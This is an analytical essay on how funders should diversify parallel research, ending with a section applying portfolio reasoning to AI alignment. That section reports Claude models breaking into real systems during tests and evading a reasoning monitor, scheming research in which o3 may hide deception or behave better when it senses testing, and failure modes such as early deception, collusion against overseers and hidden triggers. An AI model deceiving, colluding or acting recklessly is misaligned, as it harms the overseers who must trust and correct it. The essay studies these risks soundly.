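Sharing at once reduced effort. Fewer people took part, and those who did reported working 10 hours on average, compared with 14 in the group that shared at the end. Sharing at once also reduced the number of approaches, though this might only be because people submitted fewer solutions. The group that shared at once tried more approaches per solution submitted, 0.19 compared with 0.08.

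The chance that two randomly chosen solutions used the same approach gives a better comparison because it does not depend on the number of solutions. Boudreau and Lakhani's figures for how concentrated the submissions were imply that this chance was about 14 percent when people shared solutions immediately and 10 percent when they shared them at the end. Immediate sharing therefore seems to have narrowed the search as well as reduced the amount of work. Most people who submitted a solution under immediate sharing had studied their rivals closely, looking at 34 earlier solutions on average.

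Yet the group with the narrowest search and the least effort produced the best program, and only the best result counts under a best-of payoff. The experiment supports the prediction that early sharing reduces variety, but contradicts the assumption that less variety must make the best result worse. People in this group could build on the strongest solution so far, much as Kortum suggests battery researchers learn from one another.

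This problem was well suited to copying, because every program received a score that showed how good it was. Much research has no such score in its early stages. Early signs of success may mislead, as the animal tests did with Alzheimer's drugs, and researchers who all adopted the leading approach would then be making the same mistake. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against assuming that immediate sharing would work best elsewhere. They ran only one group under each rule, so a single brilliant early solution could have decided the outcome, although the group under the mixed rule fell between the other two on most measures.

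### Shared tools and AI

Researchers can also become more alike by using the same tools, even without watching their rivals. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue that when scientists share methods, data and collaborators, they trust one another's findings more, but those findings become less independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence. Open sharing of code and data can make this worse, because the early dataset or program that performs best may become the standard and crowd out equally promising alternatives.

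The same reasoning applies to AI systems that suggest ideas or analyse data. An AI system could give each researcher more approaches to consider while reducing the number considered across the field. Suppose ten researchers used to consider two approaches each, all different, and now all consider the same three suggested by an AI system. Each researcher considers one more approach than before, but the total across the field has fallen from 20 to three.

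AI could also have the opposite effect by making research cheaper. Suppose a solution is worth 100 and each approach has a 10 percent chance of success. Halving the cost of an approach from 2 to 1 raises the best number of approaches from 16 to 22. If the approaches are independent, the chance of at least one success rises from 81 to 90 percent. But if all 22 depend on the same assumption built into an AI tool, and that assumption has an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance of at least one success is only 76 percent, even if each approach still has a 10 percent chance overall. That is lower than the 81 percent for 16 independent approaches.

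Duede and Evans support their argument with historical examples and do not measure how AI affects the variety of research. Such a measurement would have to cover the whole field as well as individual users, as the example of the ten researchers shows. It would also have to separate variety from volume, as in the disclosure experiment, because people who use AI may produce more work.

### Whether researchers crowd too much

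In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, teams crowd together only if unusual approaches are costly, so the first thing to check is whether researchers find it hard to move between subfields. Tripodi, Chiaromonte and Lillo (2020), in *Knowledge and Social Relatedness Shape Research Portfolio Diversification*, studied 105,558 physicists who published between 1977 and 2009. Most worked in no more than five of 68 subfields. For 72 percent of all pairs of subfields, the number of physicists active in both was too high or too low to be due to chance. Physicists were more likely to work in a subfield if it was close to their own speciality, and more likely still if they had a co-author who specialised in it. This fits the idea that distant work is costly, although some physicists may have found the co-author because they had already decided to move.

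It takes a lot of extra funding to get scientists to change the direction of their research. Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, describes his earlier study of the US National Institutes of Health, which sometimes invites proposals on topics that it chooses. Scientists who responded proposed work that differed more than usual from their previous research, and they had a better chance of winning a larger grant. But by his estimate, 10 percent more expected funding would move scientists only about 1 percent further from their previous work. Those who won these grants tended to continue in their new direction.

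The cost of changing fields may preserve variety as well as limit it. It can keep a researcher in an unfashionable field, which Myers observes is useful if that field later becomes valuable. He leaves open how close the actual cost is to the level that would be best for society.

Biomedical researchers also seem to prefer familiar topics. Tripodi and colleagues describe a study by Foster and colleagues of the chemicals that appear together in medical articles. Researchers mostly returned to known relationships between chemicals, even as the opportunities to find new ones grew. Articles that reported new relationships earned more citations on average, but not enough to make up for the greater risk of failure. These findings fit poorly with models in which competition encourages risk, such as Dasgupta and Maskin's Proposition 5 or the model in Gross and Bergstrom's *How competition propels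 scientific risk-taking* (2025), but they don't refute them, because researchers who take few risks might take even fewer without competition.

None of this evidence shows that researchers crowd into the same approaches more than they should, and neither does the large share of Alzheimer's drug trials that targeted amyloid-beta. An approach may attract most of the effort because it is the most promising one at the time, so Acemoglu's warning about hindsight applies here too.

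We can learn little from concentration alone, as this example shows. Suppose researchers are testing ten drugs, eight against one protein and two against another. The first protein has a 50 percent chance of driving the disease, independently of the second. If a protein drives the disease, each drug against it has a 20 percent chance of working.

| Chance that the second protein drives the disease | Best division of the ten drugs | Chance of at least one success with the best division | Chance with eight and two |
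|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 and 0 | 44.6% | 43.7% |
| 20% | 8 and 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| 50% | 5 and 5 | 55.9% | 52.1% |

The same division is slightly too varied in the first row, ideal in the second and too concentrated in the third. Someone who knew only that four fifths of the drugs acted on one protein could not tell which row applied.

The history of AI research raises the same difficulty. As Duede and Evans recount, programs that manipulated symbols by fixed rules dominated the field for decades and crowded out neural networks, which later proved far more successful. Early computers had too little power, storage and data for neural networks to do well, so the concentration on symbolic programs may have been reasonable at first and excessive only later.

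Sudden changes in who works in a field offer a better test. Duede and Evans cite research on eminent life scientists who died early. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators contributed less to the field and outsiders contributed more, often with different approaches. The outsiders' papers were cited unusually often. This suggests that some fields had been neglecting good approaches, but not necessarily for the reason Dasgupta and Maskin give. Outsiders may have stayed away out of deference, or because the established group controlled access to the field.

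To test directly whether researchers choose projects that are too similar, an economist would need experts' estimates of each approach's chances of success, recorded before anyone knew the results. The economist could then calculate the efficient portfolio and compare it with the one researchers chose. Ahuja and colleagues made such estimates for COVID-19 vaccines, but used them to advise governments on how many candidates to fund, not to judge whether the developers had chosen vaccines that were too similar.

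## Choosing a way to widen a portfolio

A funder that thinks effort is too concentrated can assign approaches to teams, reserve part of its budget for neglected ones, or pay extra for results that nobody else would have produced. It can also recruit people with different beliefs and skills, or delay the sharing of interim results so that teams don't all follow the early leader. The right choice depends on how well the funder can judge the approaches and how much control it has over the researchers.

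### Sixteen boxes and eight searchers

*The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) compares several ways of organising a search, using a model small enough to solve exactly. One of 16 boxes contains a prize. Eight searchers each receive a clue that names one box, and each can open one box. A clue is right with probability 0.2 and otherwise names one of the 15 wrong boxes at random. The group succeeds if anyone opens the right box. The boxes are like research approaches, exactly one of which will work.

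| How the searchers choose | Different boxes opened, on average | Average chance that a searcher's box is right | Chance that the group finds the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| All open the best guess from the pooled clues | 1 | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| All see the pooled clues, choose for themselves and split the prize | 2.7 | 34.4% | 59.9% |
| Each follows a private clue | 6.2 | 20.0% | 83.2% |
| A coordinator uses the pooled clues to assign eight different boxes | 8 | 10.7% | 85.9% |

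Searchers who follow their own clues fail only if all eight clues are wrong, which happens 0.8⁸ = 16.8 percent of the time. Pooling the clues produces a much better single guess, because the box named most often holds the prize 38.3 percent of the time. But if everybody opens that box, seven of the eight searches add nothing. The group would do better to ignore the clues and open any eight different boxes, which would find the prize half the time.

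The coordinator does slightly better than the private searchers because some clues point to the same box. Eight clues point to 6.2 different boxes on average. The coordinator sends one searcher to each of these and the rest to other boxes, which raises the chance of success by 2.7 percentage points. Even with seven searchers, the coordinator would have an 83.6 percent chance of success.

When the searchers split the prize, they have some reason to spread out. If the most likely box has a 40 percent chance and all eight open it, each expects 5 percent of the prize, so any of them would do better alone on a box with a 6 percent chance. However, they all see the same ranking and have no way to agree on who opens which box. Nakajima assumes that each therefore picks at random, favouring the likelier boxes, and several often open the same one. If the searchers could take turns choosing, they might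 do better than 59.9 percent.

### Paying only a sole discoverer

Splitting the prize causes the same crowding here as it did with approaches A and B. Suppose two searchers compete for a prize worth 100, and the two most likely boxes have a 60 percent and a 25 percent chance of containing it. Both searchers open the first box because each expects 30 from sharing it, compared with 25 from opening the second box alone, although society would gain if one of them switched.

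Now suppose the funder pays the prize only if exactly one searcher finds it. Two searchers on the first box would each expect to earn nothing, so one of them moves to the second box and expects to earn 25. The move is also worth 25 to the funder, because it adds 25 percentage points to the chance of finding a prize worth 100.

The same is true for any number of boxes and searchers. A searcher who is alone on a box adds that box's probability to the group's chance of success and expects the same share of the prize, while one who joins somebody else adds nothing and expects nothing. Nakajima proves that if searchers don't choose at random, in every equilibrium they open the boxes the coordinator would assign, or others equally likely to be right. Dasgupta and Maskin's model of success and failure also produces the efficient portfolio in the extreme case where a team earns something only if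 its rival fails.

The rule still doesn't assign searchers to boxes. If eight searchers choose at random among eight equally likely boxes, one of which holds the prize, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (7/8)⁸, or 66 percent. About 26 percent of the time, two or more find it and nobody is paid. A public register of who is working on what would help, because latecomers could see which approaches no one had taken.

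A rival could also cancel a winner's payment by quickly reproducing the result, unless the funder counts only work finished before the first announcement. The rule gives nobody a reason to confirm a finding independently.

Giving one team priority would avoid unpaid prizes. In the two-box example, suppose a favoured searcher receives the whole prize if both searchers find it. The other expects nothing from joining the favoured searcher and 25 from moving, so the two split up, and the funder pays whenever either succeeds. Kleinberg and Oren, in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, show that a scientific community can become more productive when some researchers receive a disproportionate share of the credit. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) cites similar findings about the Matthew effect, the tendency of famous scientists to get more credit than unknown ones for similar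 work.

This is unfair to the less favoured researchers, and the right rewards may be hard to calculate. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (2016) describes a related model in which rewards that produce the best division of work always exist, but finding them is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### When the clues are copies

Private clues work well in the model because they are independent. But researchers who read the same reviews and attend the same conferences may all be following one clue. Nakajima therefore lets each searcher copy a common clue with some probability and otherwise receive an independent one. The common clue is no more accurate than the others. In the table, anyone who uses the pooled clues accounts for possible copies.

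| Chance that each searcher copies | All open the best guess | Split the prize | Follow private clues | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38% | 60% | 83% | 86% |
| 50% | 27% | 55% | 66% | 77% |
| 80% | 22% | 43% | 42% | 66% |
| 100% | 20% | 38% | 20% | 57% |

If everybody copies, all eight private searchers open the same box and succeed 20 percent of the time. The coordinator opens that box and seven others, and succeeds 57 percent of the time. Once the chance of copying exceeds about 79 percent, even searchers who split the prize do better than those who follow their clues, because the prospect of sharing leads some of them to open other boxes. A funder can therefore leave teams alone if their information is independent, but has more reason to intervene if they all rely on the same source.

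Copying also makes agreement harder to interpret. Suppose each searcher has a 40 percent chance of copying, and six clues point to one box while two point to another. The box with two clues is about 22 percent more likely to be right than the box with six, because the six are probably mostly copies of a single clue, while the two probably came from separate sources.

A funder can check for copying by asking teams to name their preferred approach before they confer. In the model, eight independent searchers name 6.2 different boxes on average, but those with a 95 percent chance of copying name only 1.4. Close agreement can also mean that the evidence is strong, so the funder should ask each team what its choice is based on.

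AI tools could become a common clue. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a January 2026 study by James Evans and colleagues of 41 million papers. Researchers who used AI published over three times as many papers as those who did not, and the tools favoured established fields over new ideas. Researchers in established fields may have adopted AI sooner, so the comparison does not prove that AI narrowed their choices.

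### Where the benchmark stops applying

The benchmark has only one prize, so the boxes' probabilities can be added together. This would not hold if several approaches could work or if they all depended on a shared premise.

Searches in the model also cost nothing. If the prize were worth 100 and each search cost 5, a coordinator who had to fix the number of searchers in advance would send six instead of eight, because the sixth searcher raises the chance of success by 5.9 percentage points and the seventh by only 4.2.

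The searchers also cannot learn from an empty box and try again. If they could all open the best remaining box in each of eight rounds, they would open the same eight boxes as the coordinator and have the same 85.9 percent chance of success, but they would take longer and might use 64 searches instead of eight.

Strong evidence removes the paradox. With 1,600 boxes, 800 searchers and clues that are still right one time in five, about 160 clues would point to the right box and, on average, fewer than one would point to each wrong box. The pooled best guess would almost certainly be right. If clues instead became less accurate as the number of boxes grew, so that only about two pointed to the right box, some wrong box would usually get more by luck, and the pooled best guess would almost always be wrong. The case for spreading out is therefore strongest early in a field's history, when nobody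 has much evidence for any approach.

### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | What the funder needs to know | Main cost | How people can game it | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign approaches | How promising each approach is and who is working on it | Moving teams away from work they know | Teams overstate the prospects of their favourite approach or relabel old work | Teams' papers look the same before and after the grant |
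| Reserve a share for neglected approaches | What other funders support, and why they rejected the rest | Better projects that lose the money | Applicants exaggerate how unusual their idea is | The funder always spends the whole share and keeps weak projects because they are different |
| Reward unique contributions | Whether two results are really the same | Less independent confirmation, and some unpaid successes | Teams that find the same result agree that one will stay silent and split the money | Teams give nearly identical methods different names |
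| Recruit people with different beliefs and skills | What candidates believe before they join | Training, and a higher risk of failure | Candidates profess unusual views to get hired | Recruits soon choose the same approaches as everybody else |
| Delay the sharing of interim results | When teams commit to an approach | Slower learning and repeated mistakes | Teams share results privately with friends | Teams choose the same approach anyway |

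Several of these signs suggest nominal variety, meaning that a portfolio has many project titles but few real alternatives. Funders can detect it with the correlation test described earlier, by asking experts what one project's failure would imply for another.

### The cost of moving scientists

In the benchmark, a searcher can open any box equally well, but scientists find it hard to change topics. Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the study of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mentioned earlier, covered about 140,000 scientists who could have applied to the agency's targeted calls. Each call offered roughly $2–3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse. Myers used the scientists' application decisions to infer how much extra money would make up for a less familiar topic.

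Scientists needed about four times as much expected funding to move one standard deviation further from their previous work. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year and called the change "qualitatively small". One example in Myers's online appendix is a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. For a fourfold increase in funding, this virologist might agree to work next on a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV instead of a dengue vaccine. Myers (2019) estimates in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to change topic by 30 percent, which is more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants.

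Costs this high can reverse a funder's decision. In the earlier example of four approaches that shared a premise, adding an unrelated approach with a 5 percent chance of success raised the chance of a solution by 3.1 percentage points. If a solution is worth 100, the new approach adds 3.1 in expected value, so it is worth funding at a cost of 2. If the funder has to pay four times as much to attract a team, the cost rises to 8 and the approach is no longer worth funding, unless the extra money also buys better research.

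Targeting grants at a neglected topic need not mean funding weaker scientists. Myers finds that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because more productive scientists apply for them. In the raw averages in the paper's appendix, reviewers scored applications for targeted calls slightly worse than other applications, but the applicants went on to publish 10.3 papers as first or last author, compared with 9.0 for other applicants.

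It is less clear how long the change lasts. Myers describes it as persistent in his 2024 lecture slides, but wrote in his 2019 article that it faded after four to five years. A funder could check by comparing winners with similar applicants who narrowly missed a grant, rather than with non-applicants, since people who apply may already be moving towards the topic.

The cheapest way to staff a neglected approach is usually to find people who already do similar work. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that similarity to their earlier work mattered much more than money when scientists decided whether to apply. If nobody suitable does similar work, the funder could pay for scientists to change direction, including the cost of retraining and new equipment. Myers knew of no grant for this purpose in 2019, although a single piece of laboratory equipment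 often costs more than $100,000.

### Reserving money without lowering the standard

The NIH's targeted calls are one way to reserve money for neglected work. Staff told Myers that they use these calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. FAS's *A National Institute for High-Reward Research* goes further by proposing a US agency that would fund only competent research that other agencies reject as unfashionable or irrelevant. The proposal accepts that some of these projects would "fail miserably".

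A gap in a portfolio may exist because nobody has noticed a good idea or because everybody has correctly rejected a bad one. In the sixteen-box model, replacing one of the eight private searchers with one who opens a box at random lowers the chance of success from 83.2 to 80.3 percent. The random searcher may add variety, but a random guess is right only one time in sixteen, while the clue it replaces is right one time in five. The coordinator's spare searchers do help, because their clues pointed to boxes that others were already opening.

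A funder should therefore judge reserved projects by their marginal value and be free to leave part of the reserve unspent. If it has to spend everything by the end of the year, staff will eventually approve projects whose only merit is that nobody else is doing them.

### Outsiders and delayed sharing

A funder can widen its portfolio through recruitment, without picking neglected approaches itself. As Acemoglu argued, people with unusual beliefs or abilities may choose these approaches even when they pay less. But outsiders often have trouble entering a field. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that people who apply for a PhD in a new discipline are at a disadvantage in admissions. A reference from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of this disadvantage. Students who do switch are less likely than other students to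 graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) finds that established researchers also face a penalty for changing direction, across fields and career stages. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* finds that a one standard deviation increase in specialisation is associated with 25.7 percent more citations per paper. By contrast, *Become a better you* (2021) finds that scientists who moved furthest from their old topics were the most likely to see their impact rise. However, those scientists chose to move, and some may have left projects that were going badly, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen if a funder persuaded others to move.

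These studies measure average performance, but a researcher's value to a portfolio depends on what they add to the projects already in it. A funder who recruits outsiders should expect them to fail more often than insiders, and should check whether they are trying approaches that insiders would not.

Delaying the sharing of results requires even less judgement about approaches. In the benchmark, searchers who follow their private clues have an 83.2 percent chance of success, compared with 38.3 percent if they all adopt the pooled best guess. Delay doesn't help if all the searchers have the same clue, and it can lead to worse results when people could improve on one another's work. In Boudreau and Lakhani's programming experiment, the group that shared solutions immediately concentrated on fewer approaches but wrote the best program.

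A funder can get some of both benefits by asking teams to commit to an approach before seeing one another's results, and to share their findings once work is under way. Sharing may need its own reward, because competing teams have reasons to keep useful results to themselves. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* concludes that a funder must compensate researchers for the advantage they give up by sharing partial progress, and that rewards proportional to each contribution help do this.

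## Deciding what counts as success in AI alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend, even when nobody is checking. Developers cannot yet guarantee this, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Researchers are trying many approaches, but most models of parallel research don't always fit alignment because they assume that only the best result counts, which is only sometimes true there.

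### Alternatives, layers and parts

Two safety methods are alternatives if developers need only one that works, as might be the case with two ways of training a model to be honest. They are layers if developers use both and harm occurs only if both fail. For example, a developer might train a model not to attack other computers and also run it on a network that blocks attacks. Two methods are parts if the system is safe only when both work. For example, a monitor that spots dangerous actions is no use unless somebody can stop those actions in time.

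Economists have studied similar differences in other settings. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), Hirshleifer contrasted public goods for which only the largest contribution counts with those for which only the smallest does. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, Michael Kremer modelled production in which a mistake in any of several tasks can spoil the product.

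Suppose one method has an 80 percent chance of working and another, independently, has a 40 percent chance. If they are alternatives or layers, only one has to work, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.2 × 0.6, or 88 percent. If they are parts, both have to work, so the chance is 0.8 × 0.4, or 32 percent. The table shows what a funder could gain from one more grant.

| Use of the grant | Chance of success if alternatives or layers | Chance of success if parts |
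|---|---|---|
| No grant | 88% | 32% |
| Raise the stronger method from 80 to 90 percent | 94% | 36% |
| Raise the weaker method from 40 to 50 percent | 90% | 40% |
| Add a new method with a 30 percent chance that does the stronger one's job | 91.6% | 34.4% |
| Add a new method with a 30 percent chance that does the weaker one's job | 91.6% | 46.4% |

When the methods are alternatives or layers, the funder should strengthen the better one, provided that raising either method's chance of working by ten percentage points costs the same. When they are parts of a system that needs both, the funder should work on the weaker one. Parallel research can still help in that case. Of the options in the table, the best use of the grant is to fund a second way of doing the weaker part's job, while a second way of doing the job of a part that already works well adds little. If the system also needed a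 third part with a 5 percent chance of working, the chance of success could not exceed 5 percent, however many approaches the funder backed for the other two.

The same arithmetic applies whether methods are used as alternatives or as layers. If they are alternatives, somebody has to find out which one works. Developers who layer the methods can skip that step because all of them are running, but they have to pay for every layer and the layers have to be compatible.

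Layers can also be worth adding when the chance of success already looks very high. Suppose a disaster would cost 10,000 and is certain without protection, while each layer costs 5 and has an independent 10 percent chance of failing. The first layer saves 9,000 on average, the second 900, the third 90 and the fourth 9. The fourth is therefore worth almost twice its cost, even though it raises the chance of safety only from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. A fifth would save only 0.9, so the funder should stop at four.

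Alignment involves all three structures. Researchers looking for a way to train a safe model are mostly exploring alternatives. A company that has released a model relies on layers, many of which have parts. Anthropic describes cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet, the tests ran without the safeguards that protect released models, and the models behaved recklessly. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the environments would alone have prevented the incidents.

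Anthropic later checked whether its newer monitors would have caught these incidents. One type, which looks for signs of sabotage and recklessness in a model's reasoning, would have missed the most serious case. The model had wrongly concluded that its target was only a simulation, and the monitor accepted that conclusion, so the same error would have defeated two layers of protection. Other monitors, which can block a dangerous action as it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

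### Recognising a method that works

In Nelson's model, tests show the air force which fighter design is good. Vaccine developers can count infections in a trial. Alignment researchers have no equally direct test, because they cannot safely put a powerful system in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, or AISI) explain that researchers must use proxies instead, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They must then judge how much the results reveal about the powerful system.

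Researchers who wrongly believe they have found a solution may release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake, whereas those who know they haven't found one can keep looking or advise against release. In most sciences, researchers correct such errors through repeated trials, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this because a single error could be catastrophic.

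An experiment by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research on scheming, in which an AI system pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing other goals, illustrates the problem. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training the o3 model to reason about rules against deception before acting. In tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate at which the model withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. The training might have removed the tendency to scheme or taught the model to hide it better, and OpenAI acknowledges that the two would look the same from outside.

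The training also made the models more likely to notice when they were being tested, and models that notice this tend to behave better. Apollo Research accepts that this could explain part of the improvement. In separate conversations meant to resemble ordinary use, the training reduced deception only from 31.4 to 14.2 percent, although OpenAI measured it differently there. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with Claude, since its tests before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found.

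False successes affect how many approaches a funder should back. Suppose each approach independently has a 10 percent chance of producing a method that works. The available tests pass every method that works, but also some that don't. Developers adopt one of the passing methods at random, or nothing if none passes.

| Approaches | Adopt a working method (tests pass 10% of bad methods) | Adopt a bad method (tests pass 10% of bad methods) | Adopt a working method (tests pass 1% of bad methods) | Adopt a bad method (tests pass 1% of bad methods) |
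|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 34% | 31% | 40% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 46% | 42% | 63% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 52% | 47% | 83% | 7.4% |

With the poorer tests, only about 53 percent of the methods that pass work, and funding more approaches does not change that share. Going from 10 approaches to 20 raises the chance of adopting a working method by about six percentage points and the chance of adopting a bad one by about five. The funder would do better to keep the 10 approaches and pay for better tests.

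The best number of approaches may even be zero. With the poorer tests, every approach lowers the expected value of the portfolio if a bad method does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a working method does good, both compared with adopting nothing. With the better tests, the threshold is about 11 times.

This problem could grow as AI systems do more of the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. The paper acknowledges that these measurements are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that its results may not carry over to research that is harder to check. AI could therefore make it much cheaper to try more approaches without making it easier to tell which ones work.

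Using methods as layers reduces the damage from false successes. With 10 approaches and the poorer tests, developers who adopted every method that passed would have at least one working method 65 percent of the time and only bad methods 23 percent of the time. If they picked just one of those methods at random, they would end up with a bad one 42 percent of the time. This assumes that the methods are compatible and that a bad one does not interfere with the rest.

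Developers would still have to judge whether the whole system was safe enough to release. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50 percent, and each paper's result is twice as likely with an honest system as with a scheming one. Ten independent results would lower that chance to about 0.1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong, and a scheming system would then produce the same results as an honest one, the chance of scheming would still be about 9 percent.

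OpenAI's results and many monitors depend on people being able to read a model's reasoning. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several protections so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. Nuclear power stations, for example, have surveillance and emergency plans as well as reliable equipment. People often picture the protections as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening only when the holes line up. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) note that AI companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted the idea. They argue that its value depends on whether different safety techniques fail under the same conditions.

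If ten safety layers each fail independently with probability 0.1, all ten fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, so nine of the layers add no protection.

Even a weak correlation removes most of the benefit. Suppose each of ten layers has a 10 percent chance of failing, which includes a 1 percent chance of a condition that defeats them all. The correlation between any two layers is then only about 0.09, but all ten fail together about one time in a hundred, which is a hundred million times as often as if they were independent.

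Choosing the next layer is then like choosing the next research approach when the existing ones share a premise. In the example where a disaster causes a loss of 10,000, a fifth layer of the same kind would reduce the expected loss by about 0.6, while an unrelated layer that failed half the time would reduce it by about 50. Dung and Mai likewise advise that research should often favour techniques that fail under different conditions, even if they fail more often.

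### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

To find out how much current techniques have in common, Dung and Mai compared seven of them.

| Technique | How it is meant to work |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People judge a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI system judges the answers, using principles that people wrote |
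| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which learns to do better than the supervisor |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner, on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjust them |
| Scientist AI | A new kind of system explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own |
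| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI systems, a model learns from the combined result, and the cycle repeats |

They then asked whether each technique was vulnerable to seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which a safety technique may well fail:

- **Safety tax:** the technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers may not use it.
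- **Capability jumps:** AI systems become extremely capable, or improve very suddenly.
- **Early deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- **Collusion:** AI systems work together against the people overseeing them.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- **Hard evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
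- **Bad generalisation:** a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

Dung and Mai judged the 49 combinations by reasoning about how each technique works and drawing on published evidence where they could find it. They ran no experiments and estimated no probabilities. For example, they considered RLHF vulnerable to capability jumps because people cannot reliably judge work far beyond their own abilities, but safe from collusion because people, not AI systems, provide the feedback.

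Other judgements rest on analogy. Researchers had produced emergent misalignment in models trained with RLHF, which shows that RLHF does not reliably prevent it. Nobody outside the company knew whether those models had also been trained with RLAIF. Dung and Mai thought RLAIF was probably vulnerable too, because it changes a model in much the same way as RLHF.

In this table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai considered the technique vulnerable.

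| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
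| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation all fit the way companies already train models, and they share five failure modes. If these judgements are right, a developer who already uses RLHF would not cover any of its weaknesses by adding the other two. Dung and Mai also cite an experiment in which RLHF combined with two other standard training methods failed to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave.

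Scientist AI has a very different pattern of failure modes, but it would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies might not use it. To succeed, it must both work and be adopted. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of working and, if it works, a 10 percent chance of being adopted. Its overall chance of success is then 6 percent. Adding an equally costly approach with an independent 60 percent chance of working would raise the overall chance to 8.4 percent, if the chance that developers adopt a working approach stayed at 10 percent. Doubling Scientist AI's chance of adoption instead would raise the overall chance to 12 percent. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue Scientist AI, because they face less pressure to keep up with competitors.

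### Whether debate and representation engineering cover each other

Dung and Mai see an opportunity in combining debate with representation engineering. In the table, debate resists early deception, but representation engineering is vulnerable to it. Representation engineering resists capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment and hard evaluation, all of which threaten debate. Bad generalisation is the only failure mode that threatens both.

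This holds only if the conditions occur one at a time. If models are deceptive from early on and also collude, debate fails because of the collusion and representation engineering because of the deception. If early deception has a 30 percent chance, collusion has a 40 percent chance, and the two are independent, the chance of both is 12 percent. But a deceptive model may be more likely to collude. If 80 percent of deceptive models collude, the chance of both rises to 24 percent.

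It is also unclear whether the two techniques can work together. Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general-purpose system that used debate. They pointed out that debate assumes a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, while developers apply representation engineering after a model has learned its abilities. They recommended research on whether a small amount of debate training could prevent deception early enough for representation engineering to work.

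### Where the table and the text disagree

Some entries in Dung and Mai's table conflict with their written analysis. For iterated amplification, the table rules out early deception and collusion, but the text describes both as possible. For Scientist AI, the table marks capability jumps as unclear, but Dung and Mai conclude in the text that these jumps are a failure mode.

These differences affect the ranking. Dung and Mai conclude that Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes. In the table, iterated amplification has two, the same number as representation engineering. In the written analysis, iterated amplification has four, including its high safety tax, while representation engineering still has two.

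The paper is also inconsistent about representation engineering. The table and the detailed analysis treat bad generalisation as one of its failure modes, because the technique might teach a model to deceive more effectively. The closing discussion implies that it is not vulnerable to this. If that were right, debate and representation engineering would between them resist every failure mode in the table. Only the detailed analysis gives a reason for its judgement, so a funder should assume that the pair remains vulnerable to bad generalisation. The discussion also calls the technique's safety tax moderate, although the detailed analysis describes the technique as low-cost.

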